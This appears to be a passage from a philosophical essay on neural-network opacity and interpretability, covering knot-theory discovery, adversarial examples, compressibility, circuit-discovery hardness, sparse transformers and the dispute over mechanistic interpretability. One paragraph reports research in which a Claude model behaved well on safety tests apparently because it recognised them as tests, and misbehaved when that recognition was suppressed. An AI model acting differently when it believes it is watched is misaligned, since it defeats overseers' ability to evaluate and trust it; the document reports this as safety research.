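### Discovery and justification

Eamon Duede has argued that opacity is often harmless, because scientists do not have to treat a network's output as a finding. Philosophers of science distinguish the context of discovery, in which scientists arrive at a hypothesis, from the context of justification, in which they show that it is true. If a network only suggests a hypothesis, and scientists then support it by other means, they do not have to justify how the network produced it. Opacity causes trouble when people treat the output as a finding or base a medical decision on it.

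Duede's best example comes from knot theory. A knot is a closed loop in space, and an invariant is a quantity that stays the same however the loop is bent, as long as it isn't cut. Some invariants are geometric and describe the space around the knot. Others are algebraic, such as the signature σ, which is a whole number. Mathematicians had imagined that the two kinds might be connected but had no precise conjecture.

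In 2021 Alex Davies and others trained a network to predict the signatures of knots from their geometric invariants. It reached an accuracy of about 0.78, well above chance, so there was probably a connection to find. The researchers then measured how sensitive the network's error was to each input. Three inputs mattered most: a number λ, called the longitudinal translation, and the real and imaginary parts of a complex number μ, called the meridional translation. The mathematicians combined them into a new quantity, the natural slope of a knot K:

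slope(K) = Re(λ/μ)

Re stands for the real part. For the figure-eight knot, λ/μ is 2√3 times the imaginary unit i, so the slope is 0. The signature is also 0.

They conjectured that the slope is always close to twice the signature, with a gap limited by the volume of the space around the knot. When they looked for exceptions they found some, so they revised the conjecture and proved the new version. It says that there is a constant c such that, for every hyperbolic knot (one whose surrounding space has a certain kind of curved geometry),

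|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) / inj(K)³

Here vol(K) is the volume, and inj(K) is small when the space contains a very short loop. The proof does not use the network, so the theorem would still be true even if the network had been right only by luck.

One could object that the researchers did not leave the network opaque, since they identified which inputs it relied on. Duede replies that they could have found the same three inputs by training the network on different combinations, without looking inside it. That is correct, but either way they learned something about what the network had learned. From its accuracy alone, they could have inferred that a connection probably existed, but very little about where to look. So the network's opacity did not weaken the theorem, but making the network slightly less opaque helped the mathematicians find it.

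In a 2026 case, people had even less need to know how an AI model reached its result. The Jacobian conjecture concerns functions that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a function stretches or shrinks space near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another function of this kind can undo the first. For example, the function that turns (x, y) into (x + y², y) has a determinant of 1 everywhere, and the function that turns (u, v) into (u − v², v) undoes it.

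By July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Terence Tao (July 2026) notes that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify, but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. A reader can verify it by calculating the determinant and showing that two different inputs give the same output, which means the function has no inverse. Someone can do both checks without understanding why the conjecture fails.

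Duede's argument is strongest in mathematics, where a proof or a calculation can settle whether a hypothesis is true. In medicine, testing one hypothesis may take a clinical trial lasting years. If a network produces a hundred hypotheses without reasons for them, researchers have little basis for choosing which to test first. Opacity then makes discovery slower and more expensive, even though it doesn't undermine the hypotheses that pass.

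### Features that people cannot grasp

The knot network relied on quantities that mathematicians already knew. A network that relied on features nobody can recognise would be harder to learn from, and some evidence suggests that image-recognising networks rely on such features. In one famous case, researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that people saw no difference, and a network labelled it a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. Researchers call such images adversarial examples, and many thought that the networks had learned accidental noise in their training pictures.

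*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner 2020) describes experiments by Andrew Ilyas and others that cast doubt on this. They trained networks only on altered images whose labels looked wrong to people, yet the networks classified ordinary photographs well. They also found that removing the fragile patterns from the training images made networks harder to fool but less accurate. Some patterns that people miss must therefore carry real information about what is in a photograph.

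Buckner connects this with a riddle posed by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are grue" fits the evidence as well as "all emeralds are green". But it implies that emeralds first examined after that date will be blue, and people expect them to be green. The date in its definition does not show that "grue" is more artificial than "green", because someone who grew up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would have to mention the date to define "green".

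W. V. Quine answered that evolution made some similarities stand out to people because noticing them helped their ancestors survive. Buckner points out that this gives people a practical reason to trust their sense of similarity, but does not show that other features are useless for prediction. Evolution did not prepare people to predict how proteins fold, and Buckner suggests that networks such as AlphaFold may succeed at this by using complicated patterns, spread along the whole protein, that people cannot take in.

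A feature that predicts well may still be an artefact, produced by the method rather than by the thing under study. A lens flare in a photograph shows where the light came from, but the flare was not in the scene. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see real contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to people. The fact that people cannot perceive a feature therefore does not show whether it is an artefact. Buckner recommends working out which design choices produce which artefacts, and checking whether very different networks pick up the same feature. Scientists can also test a feature by intervening. If they can change a pattern in a protein and get the fold they wanted, the pattern is probably not an artefact.

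People can also understand things they cannot perceive. Nobody can see the ultraviolet patterns on flowers, but biologists photograph them and understand how the patterns help bees. In experiments that Buckner cites, people shown nonsense images could often guess the labels a network had given the images. The panda is therefore good evidence that networks use features people overlook, but much weaker evidence that they use features people could never grasp.

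Boge and de Regt, in *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics*, consider what would follow if a network did use such features. On Henk de Regt's account, scientists understand a phenomenon only if they can explain it with a theory they find intelligible. One sign that a theory is intelligible to them is that they can see roughly what follows from it without exact calculation. Someone who knows that a gas consists of moving molecules can see that heating it in a closed vessel will raise the pressure, because the molecules will hit the walls harder. Theories are built from concepts, so if a network sorted particle collisions correctly using concepts that no physicist had, physicists would have the right classifications but no theory to reason with.

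Networks can learn physical quantities that nobody taught them, like the network that relied on a particle's mass. Boge and de Regt describe another that learned to predict a pendulum's motion while passing all its information through a very narrow middle layer. The units in that layer came to track the two constants in the pendulum's equation, though the network had never received them. But experiments like these can hardly reveal concepts that physics lacks, so they do not show how common such concepts are in networks.

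Particle physicists also hope to find new phenomena without a theory to guide them. One method trains a network to compress and then rebuild images of jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. If it rebuilds a new image badly, the image may show something unknown. In tests on simulated data, networks trained mostly on ordinary jets picked out jets from top quarks. But when Thorben Finke and others trained a network on top-quark jets instead, it did worse than chance at picking out ordinary ones. Top-quark jets are more complex, so the original networks had probably been detecting complexity rather than novelty.

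Physicists can make the method more reliable by using theory to specify the kind of anomaly the network should detect. This also makes its findings easier to understand, but the method then no longer searches for things that no theory predicts. Boge and de Regt suggest a compromise in which physicists train many networks, each for a different theoretical possibility. That would keep much of the chance of a discovery and make any discovery easier to understand, but physicists would mostly find things that some theory had already described.

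## Whether complexity puts large networks beyond understanding

People could fail to understand a large network even if they recognised every feature in it, because there might be too many features or too many connections between them. Arguments for this conclusion usually appeal to the network's complexity, but that word covers several things that can vary separately:

- size: how many parameters the network has
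- compressibility: how short a description of its working can be without losing what the network can do
- interaction: how much the effect of one part depends on what the other parts are doing
- search cost: how much computation it takes to find an explanation, even a short one

A network of a million units that each copy one input is large, but one sentence describes it completely. A telephone directory is hard to compress, but its entries do not interact, so a reader can look up one number and ignore the rest. Parity has a short description, although the effect of each input depends on all the others. It takes a while to find the two primes whose product is 8,051, but anyone can check in seconds that they are 83 and 97.

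### A small network that nobody fully understands

Size is the easiest aspect of complexity to measure, but it is a poor guide to how hard a network is to understand. *AlgZoo* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group, describes a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. One family finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks read the list one number at a time and carry the results forward in their hidden units.

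The version for two numbers has ten parameters. ARC also wrote an exact version by hand. For the list a, b, its two hidden units end up holding max(0, b − a) and max(0, a − b). For the list 3, 5, they hold 2 and 0, and the output units use these values to identify the first number as the smaller. The trained network follows roughly the same method and gets about one list in 13,000 wrong.

ARC believes it also more or less understands a network with 32 parameters. The next one it studied closely has 432 parameters and handles lists of ten numbers with 95.3 per cent accuracy. The researchers worked out what 5 of its 16 hidden units do. One, for instance, roughly stores the largest number before the latest one. Most of the other 11 have too many strong connections to analyse this way. The researchers used what they had learned to write a network by hand that gets 99 per cent of lists right.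 The handmade network passes Lillicrap and Kording's test of writing a network without training it, but it does not explain the trained network, because ARC could not match most of the trained network's units to its own.

The task is easy to describe, so the difficulty comes from how this particular network does it. The network that adds on a circle is much larger, with 512 hidden units, yet researchers have explained it almost completely. The contrast is partly due to ARC's demanding standard, which measures an explanation in bits. A check that had an even chance of failing adds one bit, and any remaining surprise about the network's accuracy adds more. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to choose its weights. Its explanation of the ten-parameter network totals about 40 bits, which plausibly meets the standard.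 Checking a deep network case by case would not meet it, because the number of cases grows exponentially with depth and the explanation would soon be longer than the list of weights.

### Lillicrap and Kording's argument

The best-known argument that trained networks may be beyond us is about compressibility. Lillicrap and Kording reason roughly as follows:

1. People understand a system in a meaningful sense only if they have a compact description of it.
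2. A system that performs well in a complicated world has no compact description, because most of what it must know consists of particulars.
3. People may therefore never understand such a network after training.
4. The network's architecture, error measure and learning rule do have compact descriptions, so people can understand how it comes about.

Lillicrap and Kording illustrate compressibility with two games. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, but three rules are enough for a player never to lose. Nobody knows a compact set of rules for playing Go well. People have long tried to distil the game into books, largely without success. Lillicrap and Kording think that after a player has learned a few rules, the remaining ones will generally still add a lot.

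They also stress how many games of Go there are. If a game has 800 moves with 100 reasonable options each, there are 100⁸⁰⁰ = 10¹⁶⁰⁰ possible games, and knowledge that rules out half of them still leaves about 10¹⁵⁹⁹·⁷. But a game that can be played in a huge number of ways may still have a short winning rule, as Nim does. In Nim, players take turns removing objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. The winning rule is to leave heaps whose sizes, written in binary, have an even number of 1s in every column. From heaps of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), a player should take two from the first, leaving 1, 4 and 5 (001, 100 and 101). The rule works for heaps of any size, and large enough heaps allow more possible games than Go. Until someone found this rule, Nim had no known compact rules either. Go may have none, but the number of possible games is not a reason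 to think so.

Lillicrap and Kording have more direct evidence from photographs. In 2019, methods for shrinking trained networks could not readily reduce a network that classifies ImageNet photographs below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. That is one six-hundredth the size of the network from 2012, but still far too many numbers for anyone to read. They attribute this to the number of separate facts that recognition requires. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and no general principle implies either fact. People recognise roughly 30,000 categories of object and know many such facts about each.

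### Whether understanding has to be compact

In *What Does It Mean to Understand?*, Ierusalem and Senin (2019) reply to the first premise by imagining a network with 1,000 weights and a program with 10,000 lines of code. They think we would still understand the program better, because we can trace how a mistake in one line affects everything else, and we cannot do that with a weight. If they are right, understanding a system depends mostly on whether people can follow its interactions.

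People also understand many things that do not fit into one compact description. Nobody can hold the whole of medicine in mind, but a doctor can look up what is relevant to one patient. Similarly, a rejected applicant only needed to read a path of 20 questions in the decision tree with a million endpoints. Perhaps people could understand a network in the same way, by answering one question about it at a time.

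One commenter disputes this in a reply to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an OpenAI interpretability researcher's defence of the search for full understanding. The commenter argues that answering even one question perfectly requires knowing the rest of the network, because hidden structure elsewhere could invalidate the answer. The tree avoids this problem because its other branches cannot affect the path an applicant took, but other parts of a network might affect the output being explained. Suppose unit A normally carries the network's answer, and unit B takes over whenever A is inactive. A researcher who removes A sees no change and wrongly concludes that the network does not use it. Real language models do something like this, which researchers call self-repair.

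So the first premise is too strong. People can understand a system that has no compact description if its parts are separate enough to study one at a time. How much this helps with a large network depends on how much its parts interact, which its parameter count doesn't measure. The commenter's standard is also very strict. A mechanic can explain why a car won't start without proving that no other part could have caused the fault.

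### Temperature, pressure and neurons

Physics seems to offer a counterexample to the second premise. A litre of gas contains far more molecules than any network has weights, but the gas law describes it with a few quantities such as temperature and pressure. Perhaps someone will find similar quantities for networks and brains.

Lillicrap and Kording reply that gas atoms are all alike and keep traces of their past only briefly, whereas each neuron may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. Swapping two gas molecules changes none of the quantities in the gas law. But if h₁ and h₂ in the staircase network swap outgoing weights, the output fires only when h₂ − h₁ ≥ 1, which never happens because h₁ is on whenever h₂ is. An average over the two units would miss this difference. Ierusalem and Senin add that the gas law covers very few of the questions one could ask about a gas,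 so a similar description of the brain would leave out most of neuroscience.

Averaging is only one way to get a higher-level description. The transistors of the 6502 microprocessor are not interchangeable, but engineers can describe a group of them as an adder without describing each transistor. They can do this because the group has a function that can be stated briefly. The curve detectors in InceptionV1, a trained network, can also be described by their function.

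Lillicrap and Kording reply more generally that no compact model can work where the environment has no compact description. This is convincing for a description that must contain all the information the network stores. But a telephone directory is also incompressible, and one sentence can explain how to use it. A network might likewise store a million unrelated facts and retrieve them all by the same short procedure, so people could understand how it works without knowing most of those facts. In *What does it mean to 'understand' what a neural network is doing?*, Yarkoni recommends a similar division, in which researchers largely set aside information content and study architecture and algorithms.

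Nobody knows how far the knowledge in a large network can be separated from the procedure that uses it. The separation is plausible for facts about balloons. In Go, knowing which shapes are strong may be most of evaluating a position, which might leave little procedure to describe. The second premise is therefore well supported as a claim about what networks know, but it does not establish that the way they work is incompressible.

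### What a theory of training would explain

The argument ends with the claim that people can at least understand training. Ierusalem and Senin object that understanding the code is not the same as understanding what it will do. In their view, people will understand neural networks when they can say that the best model for a task has 101 layers rather than 100. By that test, nobody understands training yet. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, by Jamie Simon, Daniel Kunin and others, concedes that researchers discovered today's training methods largely by trial and error.

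Simon and colleagues argue that a theory is nevertheless emerging, and that it will resemble mechanics in physics. One result concerns sharpness, or how strongly the error curves around the current weights. Suppose the error for a single weight w is ½sw², where s is the sharpness. The slope is sw, so a step with learning rate η turns w into (1 − ηs)w. If s is greater than 2/η, then 1 − ηs is below −1, and each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20, and a sharpness of 25 would multiply w by −1.5 at every step. When researchers train real networks on all the data at once, the sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and stays there, and theorists can now explain much of why it stops rising.

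Other regularities, called scaling laws, describe how error falls along a smooth power-law curve as networks get more parameters, data or computation. For example, if the error were proportional to N^(−0.1), where N is the number of parameters, making N ten times as large would reduce the error to about 79 per cent of its previous value. Nobody can yet reliably predict the exponent for a realistic network.

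Because these results hold for many networks at once, they cannot explain what is particular to one. The sharpness limit is the same whether a network translates text or classifies photographs, so it cannot explain why the label on the apple caused CLIP to misclassify it. Simon and colleagues say their theory "should not aim to describe everything", and that by itself it will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning. They compare it to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's goals and personality to psychology.

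A theory of training could still help people explain particular networks. Many researchers believe that training favours simple functions, but they have made this precise only in special cases. If a general version is true, trained networks are probably more compressible than their size suggests. If networks trained in different ways learn the same mechanisms, an explanation of one would carry over to others. Either discovery would come from the study of training that Lillicrap and Kording recommend, and would weaken their pessimism about understanding trained networks.

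### How hard explanations are to compute

Even a compressible network may be beyond understanding if nobody can find the short description. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied this problem mathematically for networks made of ordinary layers. One task is to find a sufficient circuit, a set of units that gives the same answer as the whole network when everything else is removed. The task can require the circuit to match the network on one input or on all possible inputs.

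Even in the staircase network, a circuit that matches the full network on one input can differ from it on another. For the input (1, 0), the network outputs 1 with or without h₂, so h₁ and the output unit are sufficient for that input. For (1, 1), the same circuit still outputs 1, but the full network outputs 0. A circuit that researchers have tested on a few inputs can fail in this way on others.

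Trying every set of units is feasible only for tiny networks, since even 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ subsets, or about 10⁹⁰. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding a sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-hard even for a single input. Computer scientists regard such problems as intractable because they expect any method that always works to take time that grows faster than any power of the problem's size. Finding a circuit that is sufficient for all inputs is harder still. The problem remains hard for shallow networks, and no efficient method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of units of the smallest. Adolfi and colleagues obtained similar results for finding small sets of units whose removal or replacement changes the network's answer.

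Some easier questions are still useful. Researchers can remove units one at a time until the network's answer changes, then put the last one back. The remaining circuit is sufficient to produce the original answer for that input, and the restored unit is necessary to it, though other units may be superfluous. For a million units, this takes at most a million steps. Adolfi and colleagues think existing automatic methods often find such circuits, which would explain why the methods' results can look convincing but include unnecessary parts or fail on new inputs.

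Worst-case hardness means that no efficient method succeeds on every possible network, but the networks people train may not be among the hard cases. Engineers routinely solve large instances of other NP-hard problems, and researchers could use the same software here because the single-input version of this problem can be translated into one of those. Adolfi and colleagues doubt that trained networks have structure that makes the problem easier, citing the mixed results of current methods, but add that their proofs "should not paralyze efforts" to interpret networks. The proofs also concern finding the smallest circuit, and people can learn a good deal from a small circuit even if a smaller one exists.

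Unlike the other obstacles, such as the limits of human memory, the computational difficulty of search would also affect a more intelligent machine, because NP-hardness applies to computers too.

*The limited upside of interpretability*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that the most efficient way to predict what a complex agent will do in an environment may be to run it there, in which case studying its internal data would offer no shortcut. The post makes an exception for coarse-grained models, which might predict reliably but could answer only some questions. The claim about shortcuts is a conjecture, and it cannot hold for all networks, because anyone who knows that the addition network adds can predict nearly all its answers without running it.

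### The dispute over full understanding

Researchers also disagree about whether full understanding is worth pursuing. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue against pursuing it in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They describe AI models as complex systems, with huge numbers of parts and countless weak, nonlinear connections. Scientists study such systems from the top down, as meteorologists do when they study the atmosphere without tracing every molecule.

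They also point to a conflict between detail and brevity. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph, less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could replace the model, they say, nobody would have needed one so large. A shorter description can cover the typical cases, but it leaves out the unusual ones, which include many of the dangerous ones.

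This is a good argument against expecting one paragraph to explain a whole network. It is a weaker argument against a collection of explanations that people consult as needed, which is all that mechanistic researchers have to promise. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, because people using the collection would have to know which cases were unusual.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also say that more than a decade of research has produced almost nothing of lasting use. In one example, a unit in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern, which vanished when researchers tried a different set of sentences. In another, researchers at Google DeepMind spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model involved in one task, and those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, in which researchers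 look for meaning in patterns of activity across many units and use those patterns to change how a model behaves.

Later that year Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, one of the leading teams in the field, said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and now chose practical problems on which it could measure success. The change is striking because Neel Nanda, who presented it in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), was also the first author of the addition study. Introducing an interview with Nanda, Robert Wiblin reports Nanda's view that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead".

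Google DeepMind's main example is Anthropic's test of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of bad behaviour on existing safety tests had fallen to zero, apparently because it recognised that they were tests. Anthropic researchers found a direction in the model's activity that tracked this recognition. When they subtracted it, the model behaved badly about 8 per cent of the time. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood very little else about what the model was doing. Google DeepMind concludes that partial understanding can be enough. It still regards full reverse-engineering as "one bet among several", but one that faces serious obstacles, including self-repair and the errors that sparse autoencoders introduce.

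The defenders reply that partial methods can stop working without warning. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* compares them to fixing broken software by changing settings until it runs. Someone who does not know why the fix worked cannot tell when it will fail, and future models may be quite different from today's. The essay also argues that progress is measurable. In 2022 an explanation of one simple behaviour used more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, while newer methods explain behaviour of similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and units. The essay acknowledges that every existing explanation scores zero on the strictest tests. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) disputes the claim that the field has been useless by listing discoveries about the insides of networks that led to better designs, such as one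 from 2013 that produced a record-setting image classifier.

The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Neither side claims that anyone fully understands a large model, and neither wants all research of the other kind to stop. They disagree mainly about how likely full understanding is and how long it would take. The 2026 studies found single neurons more readable than most researchers had believed, which weakens one reason for pessimism, but they do not address self-repair.

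### Networks trained to be simpler

Some opacity may come from how engineers build networks rather than from what the networks have to do. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models at OpenAI on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest, which were most of the weights, to zero. The sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000. The researchers then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well.

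One task was to close quoted text in Python with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects an opening mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later part of the network uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text.

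Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and checks whether the result passes a threshold. If the threshold is 0.15, two open brackets in 10 pieces of text are enough, because the average is 0.2. The same two in 40 pieces average 0.05, which is too low. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that long lists would mislead the model, and they were right. Long lists also misled dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence of understanding, because the explanation predicted a mistake that nobody had been looking for.

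A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people can explain a substantial fraction of the remaining weights one at a time, which is not true of dense models.

For simple behaviour, then, a network's opacity depends partly on how it is designed. A dense network may use a complicated method for a task that a sparse one does simply. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable dense ones. They hope instead to use sparse models to help explain dense ones. In an early experiment, they changed the signal for the type of quotation mark in a sparse model and translated that change into a dense model's activity, which made the dense model much more likely to choose the other mark.

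The results also do little to challenge Lillicrap and Kording's second premise. Any programmer could already state the rule for closing quotation marks, so it is no surprise that a compact circuit can follow it. The hard cases are abilities for which nobody has a rule, such as judging a position in Go. Gao and colleagues accept that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Larger sparse models that people can still understand would test this, but the researchers have so far struggled to build them with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights.

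### Explanations that machines make and check

Lillicrap and Kording mention another possibility, that people will never understand trained networks but superhuman AI will. Researchers already give part of the work to AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, one method produced far too many features for people to label, so researchers had smaller AI models label them. Google DeepMind's team now has AI agents carry out some of its investigations.

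Whether having an AI study a network helps people understand it depends on what the AI produces. If it finds a short explanation that people can follow, they understand the network as well as if a colleague had found it. The discovery that some networks multiply by adding exponents would be just as illuminating if an AI had made it.

A machine might instead produce an explanation that is correct but far too long to read. People could then have good reason to believe a claim about the network without understanding why it is true, as with the four-colour theorem. ARC is working towards something like this, with algorithms meant to estimate from a network's structure how it will behave, including how often it will do something rare. If a network fails once in a billion inputs, a test on a million inputs has a 99.9 per cent chance of finding no failures, so an estimate based on the network's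 structure could be very valuable. ARC describes this approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not as interpretability, because it doesn't require anyone to be able to read the explanation.

The most tempting arrangement is an AI that answers people's questions about a network one at a time, in plain language. Each answer could give real understanding if it were faithful, but Claude's explanation about carrying the 1 shows that a clear answer can be wrong. People can check the answers by asking for predictions. If the AI says that a certain unit carries the network's answer, it should also be able to predict what changing that unit will do, and a person can run the experiment. This is quick for one input, but checking a claim about every possible input can be as hard as the problems Adolfi and colleagues studied.

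People already accept explanations that nobody fully grasps. No single engineer understands every part of an airliner, but usually someone understands each part, and others can question that person. If only machines understood the parts of a network, nobody could take that role. Simon and colleagues make a similar point in reply to the suggestion that AI will understand itself before we do. They argue that people need some theory they can follow unless they are willing to let AI systems police themselves.

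Well-founded trust also requires a checker that people have reason to rely on. A program that checks formal proofs can be short enough for people to read, so they can trust it without relying on another opaque network. If a language model judges another model's explanations, people would first have to test it on networks they already understand, such as the one that adds on a circle, and then decide how strongly its success there supports trusting it on networks they don't understand.
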